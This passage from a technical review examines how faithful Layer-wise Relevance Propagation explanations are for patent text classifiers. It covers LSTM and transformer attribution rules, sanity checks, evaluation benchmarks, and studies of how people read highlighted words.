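$$h_1' = \max(0,\ \text{polymer} + \text{water} + 3) = 6$$

$$\text{Chemistry} = 2h_1' - h_2 - 6 = 5$$

No word in the vocabulary has a negative value, so both networks give the same score for every text. These are the LRP scores:

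| Network and rule | polymer | paper | water | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 6 | −2 | 1 | none |
| Rewritten, bias keeps its share ($\delta = 0$) | 6 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rewritten, bias spread over inputs ($\delta = 1$) | 12.5 | −6.5 | −1 | none |

With $\delta = 1$, "water" changes from evidence for Chemistry to evidence against it, although the network behaves the same way. The scores in every row add up to 5, so a conservation check does not detect the change.

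With $\delta = 0$, the scores stay the same, as they do for ReLU networks in general, because LRP is then gradient × input and the gradient depends only on the function. The claim that LRP lacks implementation invariance, which *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats for LRP as a whole, is therefore too broad. It applies to the setting in the patent study, but not to the default in Arras and colleagues' sentiment study as long as all the non-linear functions are ReLUs. In an LSTM, LRP replaces the slope of each tanh with a ratio, and these ratios don't combine across layers the way slopes do.

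Rewriting every network into a standard form before running LRP would remove the known sources of disagreement, such as two consecutive weighted sums that could be one. In our example, the standard form might have no biases in the hidden layer wherever the output can absorb them, which would turn the rewritten network back into the original. But this approach needs a standard form for each kind of network, and a reason why the explanation of that form is the right one. For ReLU networks, letting the bias keep its share of the relevance achieves the same thing with less work.

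### Randomising the weights

An explanation should also change when the network does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this by replacing the trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the last layer to the first, and comparing the explanations before and after. An explanation that stays the same when the weights are random can't show a developer what the network has learned.

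Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, applied the test to image classifiers and found that the explanations from several LRP rules barely changed when they randomised the later layers. Explanations for different classes were also nearly the same, such as those for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in one photograph with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

The cause is that this rule never passes down a negative share. In the three-word network, it divides the relevance of $h_1$ into 67% for "polymer" and 33% for "water", and that of $h_2$ into 67% for "paper" and 33% for "water". Now imagine further layers on top, with two units each. One unit passes 60% of its relevance to the left-hand unit below and 40% to the right-hand one, and the other does the reverse:

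| Layer | Left-hand unit: polymer / paper / water | Right-hand unit: polymer / paper / water |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 67% / 0% / 33% | 0% / 67% / 33% |
| One layer up | 40% / 27% / 33% | 27% / 40% / 33% |
| Two layers up | 35% / 32% / 33% | 32% / 35% / 33% |

Each row is an average of the one before, and averages of averages become more and more alike. After a few more layers, it hardly matters which class score we start from. Rules with negative shares can avoid this because they subtract as well as add. In the original network, for example, $h_1$ got 120% of the Chemistry score and $h_2$ got −20%.

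To measure the effect, Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass from two unrelated sets of random relevances and checked how similar the results became as they moved down through the layers. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the results were practically identical even in a six-layer network. They also converged with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, despite the negative shares. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, they converged less in one of the two large networks. The proportional rule did not converge, as expected for a method that amounts to gradient × input. Using it only for the last layers, with an alpha-beta rule below, reduced the convergence in one large network but not in the other.

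A later experiment by Sixt and Landgraf shows how easy the problem is to overlook. They trained a network to answer questions about pictures of simple objects. LRP with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ highlighted the objects in question particularly well, as other researchers had reported, but the highlights stayed the same when Sixt and Landgraf used it to explain a wrong answer. LRP could locate the object because information about the question enters the network in the middle, but it could not show why the network preferred one answer to another.

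### The reply from LRP's developers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, a group that includes several of LRP's inventors, object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. They give three reasons:

- **Noise does well.** The test rewards explanations that look different after randomisation, and pure noise looks different every time. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient methods may pass partly for that reason.
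- **Randomising the last layers doesn't erase everything.** If the early layers ignore a lake in the background, no random layer on top can make the network respond to it, so a faithful explanation will leave the lake blank both times. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one activation is ten times as large as another and its random weight is positive, the smaller one contributes more only about 3% of the time.
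- **Some networks have connections that skip layers.** In one such network, randomising a layer left the class scores largely as they were, so the explanation should not have changed much either.

They also ran deletion tests on 1,000 photographs, replacing the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies. Several versions of LRP did clearly better than the gradient methods, although they had looked worse in the randomisation test.

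These are good reasons not to treat the amount of change as a measure of quality. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the results depend on the task, since a method that had failed the original test passed it on specially designed images. But Binder and colleagues accept that randomising a network should change its explanations, and they recommend the test as a yes-or-no check. Their reply also does not explain the cat and spaniel result, which came from comparing two classes with different scores in a single trained network, with no random weights.

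More recent work still treats this as a problem for some backward rules. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists failed sanity checks as the typical weakness of methods with modified backward rules. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests that such methods show what input information the network uses in its decision, rather than a score for each input. On a patent claim, such a method could highlight every technical term the network processes, whichever class we ask about.

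### Whether the patent study is affected

Shajalal and colleagues use the epsilon rule, and the plain proportional rule in the fully connected layers. Neither is among the rules that Sixt and colleagues found to ignore later layers. The epsilon rule is the proportional rule with a small stabiliser, and the proportional rule did not converge in their tests. Setting negative scores to zero before colouring the words would not cause the convergence, which arises earlier, during the backward pass.

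The evidence for recurrent networks is indirect, though. Sixt and colleagues tested only image classifiers. They expect rules without negative shares to converge in LSTMs too, but say that how LSTMs behave still has to be measured. An LSTM reading a 300-word claim is in effect a network with hundreds of layers, so such a rule would be a particularly bad choice for the patent Bi-LSTM. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* supports the general pattern for image classifiers, where the methods that left the gradient unmodified all responded to random weights.

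Anyone with the trained networks could check this in an afternoon. For the paper-coating claim, we would run LRP from the Chemistry score and from the Textiles score, then randomize the output layer's weights and repeat. The comparison should use the signed scores, because explanations that differ only in sign look the same without them. If the same words were highlighted every time, the highlights would not explain the choice of class.

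## What changes when the classifier is a transformer?

Shajalal and colleagues named transformers as a next step for their patent networks, and BERT-type classifiers are now common in patent work. The epsilon rule still covers the ordinary weighted sums in a transformer, but not attention, where the network multiplies together numbers that it has computed from the text. Researchers have proposed competing rules for this step, which can give the same word quite different scores.

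### A weighted sum whose weights depend on the words

An attention layer computes three vectors for every token, called the query, the key and the value. To update token $j$, it compares the query of $j$ with the key of each token $i$, which gives a match score $Z_{ji}$. Softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

$$Z_{ji} = \frac{Q_j \cdot K_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ji} = \frac{e^{Z_{ji}}}{\sum_k e^{Z_{jk}}}, \qquad O_j = \sum_i A_{ji} V_i$$

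Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. BERT puts a special token in front of every text, and a classifier usually computes its class scores from the final vector of that token. Suppose this token attends to only two words, "polymer" and "water", with match scores of 1.1 and 0. The weights are then 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are 4 and 8, the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5, which we can take as the Chemistry score. (The numbers are invented, and each value is a single number for simplicity.)

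Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, treat the weights as if they were fixed, like the weights of an ordinary layer. The proportional rule then applies:

$$R_{V_i} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji} V_i}{O_j}\, R_{O_j}$$

"Polymer" gets 3 and "water" gets 2. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. It amounts to signal-take-all with the attention weight as the gate, and it can miss the same kind of word. Suppose an early layer uses "free of" to change the key of "milk", so that "milk" gets a low weight in later layers. CP-LRP assigns "free of" no relevance for that change, because no relevance reaches the keys.

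Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, send half of the relevance to the weights:

$$R_{A_{ji}} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{ji} V_i}{O_j}\, R_{O_j}$$

The values get the other half by the same formula. The relevance of the weights then has to pass through the softmax to the match scores:

$$R_{Z_{ji}} = Z_{ji}\left(R_{A_{ji}} - A_{ji} \sum_k R_{A_{jk}}\right)$$

Finally, the query and the key each take half of what reaches the match score. In the example, the two methods give these results:

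| Where the relevance goes | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| "polymer", through its value | 3 | 1.5 |
| "water", through its value | 2 | 1 |
| "polymer", through its key | 0 | −0.2 |
| "water", through its key | 0 | 0 |
| special token, through its query | 0 | −0.2 |
| Total | 5 | 2.1 |

The negative numbers make sense because the higher match score of "polymer" lowers the output. If both match scores were zero, each word would have a weight of 0.5 and the output would be 6. The higher score moves weight away from "water", which has the larger value. AttnLRP captures this effect, but CP-LRP can't.

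But the AttnLRP scores no longer add up to 5. The weights received 2.5, and only −0.4 came out of the softmax. You et al. describe AttnLRP's rules as conserving relevance locally. Arras, Puri et al. (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, write that the softmax rule doesn't conserve it, and the example supports them. They defend the rule by comparing the softmax to a bias, since it produces weights even when every match score is zero.

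In the LSTM tests, splitting relevance equally between gate and signal did about as well as removing random words. Achtibat and colleagues nevertheless report that AttnLRP is more faithful than existing methods on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral and Flan-T5 and on image transformers. Evidently, a product rule that fails in an LSTM can work in a transformer.

### The layer that makes relevance vanish

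Transformers also contain LayerNorm, which subtracts the average from a set of numbers and divides the result by their standard deviation. It turns 1 and 3 into −1 and 1. It also turns 2 and 6 into −1 and 1, because doubling all the inputs changes nothing. Gradient × input adds up the effects of scaling the inputs, so its scores here must add up to zero. Ali and colleagues prove that the share of relevance that survives the layer is

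$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the small constant that keeps the layer from dividing by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, about 0.1% survives.

CP-LRP treats the divisor as a constant, which makes the layer linear, so the usual rule can pass the relevance on. In practice, one can mark the attention weights and the divisors as constants and run ordinary gradient × input instead of programming each rule separately. Arras and colleagues found a similar shortcut for AttnLRP that ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

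Ali and colleagues tested the two changes separately. They started with a text made entirely of "unknown" tokens, put the original tokens back in order of relevance, and recorded the probability of the correct class. The table gives the area under that curve for two sets of film reviews, where higher is better:

| Method | SST-2 (sentences) | IMDB (whole reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 |
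| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| Attention weights held constant | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| LayerNorm divisor held constant | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the LayerNorm change. Holding the attention weights constant made little difference on the sentences, and without the LayerNorm change it slightly hurt the result on whole reviews. Most of the later literature is about the dispute over attention, though the attention change had the smaller effect in these tests.

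### Relevance for a word's position

Attention alone ignores word order, so a transformer needs a separate signal for each token's position. BERT adds a learned position vector to each word vector before the first layer. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier LRP methods for transformers had no rule for this signal, and they divide the relevance of each sum between the word and the position. If one entry is the sum of 1.5 from the word and 0.5 from the position, and its relevance is 2, the word gets 1.5 and the position gets 0.5.

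Many newer models rotate each token's query and key in every layer, by an angle that depends on the token's position. For these models, Bakish and colleagues start from AttnLRP and collect a position score for each token in each layer from the relevance of its rotated query and key. They then add the position scores to the word scores.

On LLaMA-2 7B, trained to classify film reviews, the method lowered one measure of error from AttnLRP's 7.6 to 6.5. The paper also reports a 51.41% improvement for a much smaller model, Tiny-LLaMA, but that figure matches the variant that uses only position scores. The full method lowered the error from 8.07 to 4.92, or 39%. On another of the four measures for Tiny-LLaMA, it did slightly worse than AttnLRP (4.08 against 4.03), although the paper reports improvements on all four. For predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles, the gains were between 0.5%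 and 3%.

Position scores alone did almost as well as AttnLRP on the larger model, but this may have less to do with position than the name suggests. In models that rotate queries and keys, a token's position score is the relevance that flowed through its query and key. The score may therefore be high because other tokens gave that token a large attention weight, wherever it stood.

The method adds up only positive relevances. If the entries in a word's vector have relevances of 3 and −4, the word gets 3 instead of −1. A patent examiner therefore can't tell from these scores whether a word counted for or against the class.

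### The order of multiplication

You and colleagues found a simpler problem with splitting products in half. A network that computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two first. The result is the same, but the relevance is not:

| Method | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

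The number outside the brackets receives half of the relevance, and the two inside share the other half. This breaks implementation invariance, and unlike in the earlier ReLU example, the violation doesn't depend on how the rule treats a bias.

The leave-one-out scores don't depend on the order, but they add up to 72 instead of 24. Integrated Gradients, starting from zeros, would give 8 to each number in both orders. Signal-take-all would also give the same scores in both orders. If 4 is the value, it gets all 24, and 2 and 3 get nothing. CP-LRP thus avoids the dependence on order, but it ignores 2 and 3, even though setting either to zero would make the product zero.

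To see whether the effect matters in a trained network, You and colleagues used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so the layer multiplies queries, keys and values directly and a programmer can choose the order. They trained such a network to recognise handwritten digits, with about 85% accuracy, and computed each prediction in both orders with the same weights. The two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07, so neither order gave a useful estimate of the effect of removing a pixel. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both orders, but they correlated with leave-one-out at −0.37, which shows that invariance does not guarantee agreement with leave-one-out.

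Standard attention applies a softmax between the two matrix products, so they can't be reordered. The experiment shows that the rule is unreliable in principle, but how much this affects BERT is still unknown.

The same problem could affect software that makes LRP easier to apply. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which has a rule for each elementary operation, such as addition or matrix multiplication, instead of one for each type of layer. Earlier software needed new code for every new architecture. With rules for 47 operations, DynamicLRP covered 31,440 of the 31,465 computing steps in 15 quite different networks. A patent office could apply it to a new classifier without first adapting LRP to it. But rules for individual operations follow whatever order of operations the programmer chose.

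DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 on a deletion test with an image transformer, and DynamicLRP did slightly better than the software package Zennit on a convolutional network (1.77 against 1.69). For the transformer, Lee and Millan Arias skipped the softmax, as CP-LRP does, so the tie isn't evidence for the softmax rule. The paper also uses a rule for additions that shares out relevance in proportion to absolute size. As in the earlier example of 6 − 1, this makes an input that lowered the result appear to have raised it. Transformers add the input of each layer to its output, so the choice of rule for additions could affect every word score.

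### Two yardsticks, two winners

You et al. also compared the rules on BERT, using sentences from film reviews (SST) and whole reviews (IMDB). They measured how well each method's scores correlated with leave-one-out, and ran a deletion test in both directions. The deletion score is the gap between the averages for the two directions. Higher is better in every column. Attention rollout, also compared, multiplies the attention weights through all the layers.

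| Method | SST: correlation | SST: deletion | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On sentences, CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out, and You and colleagues conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. They describe two ways it can fail. When all match scores are equal, the weights are equal too, and LRP spreads relevance evenly over words that may have contributed nothing. When the match scores are large but similar, the slopes of the softmax poorly predict what would happen if a word were removed.

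The deletion test reverses the ranking of the two methods on sentences, and the difference in correlation nearly disappears on whole reviews. Even a correlation of 0.52 explains only about a quarter of the variation in the leave-one-out scores, and a correlation of 0.26 explains about 7%.

The leave-one-out row is the most awkward, because you and your colleagues call these scores the ground truth for importance, yet on whole reviews they do less than half as well in the deletion test as either version of LRP. Part of the reason is probably that long reviews repeat their verdict. Leave-one-out gives repeated evidence scores near zero, as it did with "channel", so it ranks those words almost arbitrarily. The set-up may also contribute. For whole reviews, the deletion test removed blocks of 16 tokens, while leave-one-out removed one token at a time, and the 16 separate effects needn't add up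 to the effect of removing the block.

So neither test measures faithfulness as such. The correlation measures how well an explanation predicts the effect of removing one token, and the deletion test measures how well it ranks words for removing many. An applicant who wants to strike a single word from a claim cares about the effect of that one removal, and can find it directly by running the classifier again without the word. The deletion test is more useful to a developer who suspects that the classifier relies on a law firm's boilerplate to assign a class.

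The two measures also conflict when the rules are changed in only some layers. You and colleagues replaced AttnLRP's rule with CP-LRP's in different sets of layers. On sentences, changing only the last six of BERT's twelve layers gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than changing all of them, while changing only the first six gave 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule does most harm in the middle and late layers. But on whole reviews, changing only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20 while improving the deletion score from 6.36 to 6.67, so tuning the rules by one measure would have made the other worse.

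Removing a word from a transformer isn't simple either, because the effect depends on how we remove it. You et al. hide the token from attention, so the other tokens take over its weight. In the example with "polymer" and "water", hiding "polymer" gives "water" the full weight and raises the output from 5 to 8, while hiding "water" lowers it to 4. The leave-one-out scores are therefore −3 and 1, whereas CP-LRP gives 3 and 2. If we instead set only a word's value to zero and keep the attention weights fixed, the effects are 3 and 2, the same as the CP-LRP scores. "Polymer" therefore counts as evidence against Chemistry under the first method of removal and as evidence for it under the second.

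You et al. acknowledge that hiding tokens may produce texts unlike the training data. They also note that they studied only a small arithmetic example, a simple linear-attention network and BERT, and did not compare all available rules. They don't offer a remedy, but they suggest treating a whole attention block as one unit in the backward pass, so that the order of operations inside it no longer matters. They haven't tested this. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, the scale of the scores and how densely they cover the text can also affect evaluation results.

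### A test with a known answer

Arras and colleagues used a third yardstick, the grammar test that Poerner and colleagues had applied to LSTMs. They took 29,000 natural sentences and explained the difference between a language model's scores for the singular and plural forms of a verb. The table shows how often the verb's subject, which is the right answer, was among the two highest-scoring tokens, counting only sentences in which the model chose correctly:

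| Method | BERT (base) | GPT-2 (small) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| Size of the gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

AttnLRP beats CP-LRP on BERT and Llama but loses to it on GPT-2. A related method, ALTI-Logit, beats both on GPT-2 with 86.7%. Arras and colleagues write that they don't yet understand why the model families differ so much even though their components are similar. Gradient × input, which gives the same scores as LRP in a plain ReLU network, is no better than chance on GPT-2. Relevance vanishing at LayerNorm would produce this kind of result.

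For BERT, the size of the gradient alone does as well as AttnLRP, and it also did best on BERT in the planted-word study by Bastings and colleagues. But the size can't show whether a word counted for or against a class.

Even the better explanations put most of their positive relevance on words other than the subject. For BERT, AttnLRP put 26% on the subject, compared with 4% for random scores. Some of the rest may be justified, because other words can also indicate whether the verb should be singular or plural.

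The known answer can also be wrong. Arras and colleagues found that an earlier benchmark of this kind had always treated the first subject in the sentence as the correct answer, even if it belonged to another verb. Correcting this raised ALTI-Logit's score for GPT-2 on the benchmark's measure from about 0.60 to 0.81.

### Fragments, long documents and many labels

An LRP explanation of a transformer patent classifier would be subject to all of these disagreements, and patents would add others. BERT might split "methacrylamide" into three fragments, with relevances of 3, −2 and 1. Adding them gives the word a relevance of 2 and preserves the total. But a test that hides one fragment at a time, like the one You and colleagues use, would leave the network with pieces of a different word, so it would be better to remove whole words. Arras and colleagues suspect that BERT's lower scores in the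 grammar test come from its tokeniser, which produces longer inputs, and chemical names would lengthen them further.

Length is also a problem for the evaluation. Lee and Millan Arias tested DynamicLRP on question answering and skipped texts longer than the models' limit of 512 tokens, which excluded less than 1% of their examples. Doing the same with patents would exclude almost every full text. A classifier could instead read a patent of 12,500 tokens in about 25 pieces and average their class scores. LRP would then divide the relevance among the pieces in proportion to their scores, as it does with pooling in a convolutional network. If the classifier took the highest score instead, 24 of the 25 pieces would receive no relevance.

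Each piece would also begin with its own special token, whose starting vector is the same for every patent. Part of the relevance ends up on these tokens. As with the bias, the explanation should show that share separately, because it can't be attributed to any word in the patent.

Relevances are easier to interpret when a patent can have several labels. With a sigmoid for each class and a 50% cut-off, the classifier assigns a class when the class score is above zero. Relevances that add up to the score therefore explain how far the patent is from the decision boundary, which they can't do with a softmax. A rare subclass may have a strongly negative bias, say −5, so the words have to contribute more than 5 before the classifier assigns it.

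To explain why a classifier assigned a patent to one subclass rather than a neighbouring one, LRP can start from the difference between the two scores. Arras and colleagues did this for verbs, and Ali and colleagues did it for positive and negative sentiment in DistilBERT. The latter found that the model used names as a shortcut, much as a patent classifier might use a law firm's stock phrases. Names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed film reviews towards a positive rating, and "chan" and "castro" towards a negative one. The relevance of a difference equals the difference of the relevances (apart from the stabilising constant), so explaining all 66 pairs among a patent's twelve symbols takes twelve backward passes.

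The generative classifiers of Jiang and colleagues, which write a justification before each code, would need a different starting point. LRP would begin with the score of the next token in the code, for example the final letter of H03L, and divide it among everything the model had processed up to then, including both the claims and its own justification. If most of the relevance fell on the claims and almost none on the justification, a reader would have reason to doubt that the justification had much influence on the choice.

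## What do people conclude from highlighted words?

Shajalal and colleagues expect highlighted words to make a prediction easier to understand and to help bring neural patent classifiers into practical use. Grzeszczyk and Grzeszczyk hoped that LIME's word weights would win managers' trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much its users trust it. But a patent office needs examiners to trust a classifier more when it is right than when it is wrong, and a general rise in trust doesn't ensure that.

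### Guessing the class from the evidence

In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested what readers could do with explanations from nine methods. They trained convolutional networks to sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative, and scientific abstracts into computer science, mathematics and physics. Each method picked the three most relevant words or short phrases in a text. LRP scored a phrase by adding up the relevances of its words. The readers were 367 crowd workers for the reviews and 121 graduates and postgraduate students for the abstracts. In every task, half of the texts were ones the network had misclassified.

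Correct answers earned 1 point if they were confident and 0.5 if they were hesitant. Wrong answers lost the same amounts, so guessing gives an average score near zero.

In one task, readers saw the same text with highlights from two networks and chose the more reasonable network. One network was clearly worse (an F1 score of 0.81 against 0.90 for the reviews). For the reviews, every method scored between −0.07 and 0.07, no better than random highlights. For the abstracts, LRP with phrases reached 0.24 when both networks were right but −0.01 when both were wrong. The researchers also noticed that when two explanations were otherwise of similar quality, readers preferred the one with more highlighted phrases. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to choose between two patent classifiers by looking at their highlights.

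Another task hid the text and showed only the three words or phrases. Readers guessed the class, and a method scored when they guessed the class that the network had chosen, even if the network was wrong:

| Method | Reviews, network right | Reviews, network wrong | Abstracts, network right | Abstracts, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, words | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| LRP, phrases | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
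| LRP, words | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Random phrases | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Random words | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

LIME wins this comparison easily, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni count its high scores on wrong predictions as a success, because the task was to justify whatever the network had decided. Those scores should worry an examiner, because LIME's words supported the wrong class almost as convincingly as the right one, and the network had given all of these predictions a probability above 90%. LRP's words were much less convincing when the network was wrong, at least on the reviews, so they might have made an examiner suspicious. That may only be because LRP's explanations were weaker, since the task didn't measure whether either method had found the words that the network used.

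Phrases did better than single words, and random phrases from the abstracts did about as well as LRP's single words. The researchers therefore advise showing LRP's words with their context.

The last task used uncertain predictions, with a probability below 70%. Readers saw the predicted class, the probabilities and the evidence for and against, again without the text, and guessed the true class. They mostly chose the class the network predicted. Even with random words as evidence, their average score was 0.53 on reviews the network classified correctly and −0.43 on those it got wrong. LRP with phrases had the best overall score on the abstracts, at only 0.17.

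In one abstract from this task, odd highlights exposed the network's mistake. The network chose physics with a probability of 0.48 and gave the correct class, computer science, only 0.07. The phrases LRP highlighted as evidence for physics included "the Wasserstein distance" and "derive policy gradients". The reader saw that these had little to do with physics and confidently chose computer science.

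### The same red on short and long words

Even if LRP scored every word correctly, a reader might misjudge those scores from the colours. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowd workers 150 short review sentences each, with words in random shades of red, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one particular word had been to the model. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the 7,500 ratings to separate the effect of colour from other influences.

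Colour affected the ratings most by far, as it should. But at the same shade, ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. In a second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, they rose up to about 15 characters and then levelled off. A third study, with 60 people and scores from Integrated Gradients instead of random ones, also found an effect of word length. The researchers suspect the cause is the coloured area, since a longer word has a bigger red box.

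Chemical names are an extreme case. "Methacrylamide" has 14 letters, so its box is three and a half times as wide as that of "acid". If both words have the same relevance, a German reader would probably think the longer one is more important. The effect on English readers is hard to predict, because their ratings were already falling at that length. The English study also left out words of 20 or more characters, for which it had only eight ratings, so it doesn't cover names like "polyvinylpyrrolidone".

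Bar charts would be safer for such names. When Schuff and colleagues drew a bar for each word instead of shading it, the effect of word length disappeared. Correcting the shades with their statistical model worked less well because it replaced one distortion from word length with another.

A word's position in the sentence affected the ratings only in the German study. In both languages, words in longer sentences received lower ratings. The English sentences had at most about 11 words and punctuation marks, so nobody knows how strong this effect is in a 300-word patent claim.

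Readers also let their own opinions affect their ratings. They rated words with a strongly positive or negative meaning higher than neutral words of the same colour. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter, although the colour showed that it did. Readers of a highlighted patent would likewise rate "acid" as more important than its shade indicates and "about" as less important. A developer looking for shortcuts in the classifier may therefore overlook a stock phrase that they think can't matter, even when the highlight is faithful.

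How important a word seems can also depend on the colour of its neighbours, which matters because many technical terms consist of several words. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) analysed 100 crowd workers' ratings of sentences from Wikipedia. When the colours were random, a word in a phrase such as "New York" seemed more important if the word to its left was darker, but a darker neighbour outside the phrase made it seem less important. With scores from a real model, the direction of the effect changed, which makes it hard to correct for. The paper presents the result as proof that such effects exist in one common setting. For a term such as "calcium carbonate" or "polyvinyl alcohol", the simplest remedy is to add up its words' relevances and give the whole term one colour, which LRP's conservation allows.

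### Accepting a wrong prediction

The larger worry is that people accept a wrong class because the explanation seems reasonable. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people solve tasks from three datasets with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct.

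Several later studies had similar results. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), participants were fairly confident in correct predictions with or without an explanation, but their confidence in wrong predictions tended to rise as they were given more explanation.

The format of the explanation seems to matter too. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Written reasoning made people significantly more likely to follow the wrong suggestions (p = 0.004), but highlights in the text had no significant effect (p = 0.48). This doesn't prove that highlights are harmless, but it suggests that the written rationales in the newer patent studies carry a greater risk than LRP's coloured words. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two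 other studies from 2026 in which people were often persuaded by a language model's explanation of its own wrong answer.

People may also accept a bad model without any explanation. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants saw predictions of academic success from a model that used only race and gender, although better information such as grades was available. They agreed with the model most of the time, whichever explanation they received. Even a group that saw only eight predictions and learned that computer scientists had built the model agreed with it most of the time. Only a minority called the model unfair or biased, and they could not accurately say what was wrong with it.

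According to research reviewed in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations can stop people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions, but only if they make checking a suggestion easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. LRP's marks could make it easier to check the class of a long patent if they lead the examiner quickly to the one paragraph that the class depends on. They would not help if they colour forty technical terms and the examiner still has to read the whole text.

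People can also err by rejecting correct predictions. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites work in which some users hesitated to accept predictions from models much more accurate than humans, even when the models gave explanations. A strange highlight could cause the same hesitation. If the network correctly chose Chemistry because of "in an amount sufficient to", an examiner who saw that phrase in red might well overrule it.

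### Readers of legal documents

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on highlights with patent examiners or attorneys. The closest study is probably *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023), which recruited 206 students from nine US law schools. The students read three legal complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) and answered questions about them. All the students had a machine-written summary, and half also saw highlights on the words that the summarising network had given the most attention. The software recorded once per second which lines were on the screen.

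The highlights didn't change how much time the students spent on each part of a document. In one of the three complaints, the students with highlights worked through the text more uniformly. Nielsen and colleagues take the unchanged reading times as a sign that machine assistance need not lead lawyers to give up their professional judgement. That goes a little far, because a lawyer can read every page at the usual pace and still believe a wrong label. Professional editors had also judged the summaries acceptable, so the experiment couldn't show what highlights do when the machine is wrong.

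Nielsen and colleagues review earlier experiments with highlighted words in legal texts, which had mixed results. In one, lawyers checked a machine-written summary faster and trusted it more when they had highlights. In another, highlights from a model that predicted legal decisions did not demonstrably make people faster or more accurate.

A patent office could test how highlights affect its own examiners' decisions. It would give three groups of examiners the same claims, labelled with a mix of right and wrong classes. One group would see no highlights, one would see LRP's highlights and one, as a control, would see highlights on random technical nouns. The office would then count the wrong classes each group accepted and the right ones it rejected.

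### Switching off a feature

The best use of LRP's marks with human readers so far asks them to change the network instead of approving its predictions. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, worked with convolutional text classifiers that had 30 filters each:

1. LRP distributes the output of each filter, instead of a class score, among the words of every training text.
2. A program collects the phrases with the highest relevance for a filter into a word cloud, with larger type for phrases that activate it more strongly.
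3. Ten crowd workers look at the cloud and choose the class that it fits, or answer that it could be either.
4. If the majority doesn't choose the class that the filter supports in the network, the researchers switch the filter off by setting its weights in the last layer to zero.
5. They retrain the last layer on the original data and leave the rest of the network as it was.

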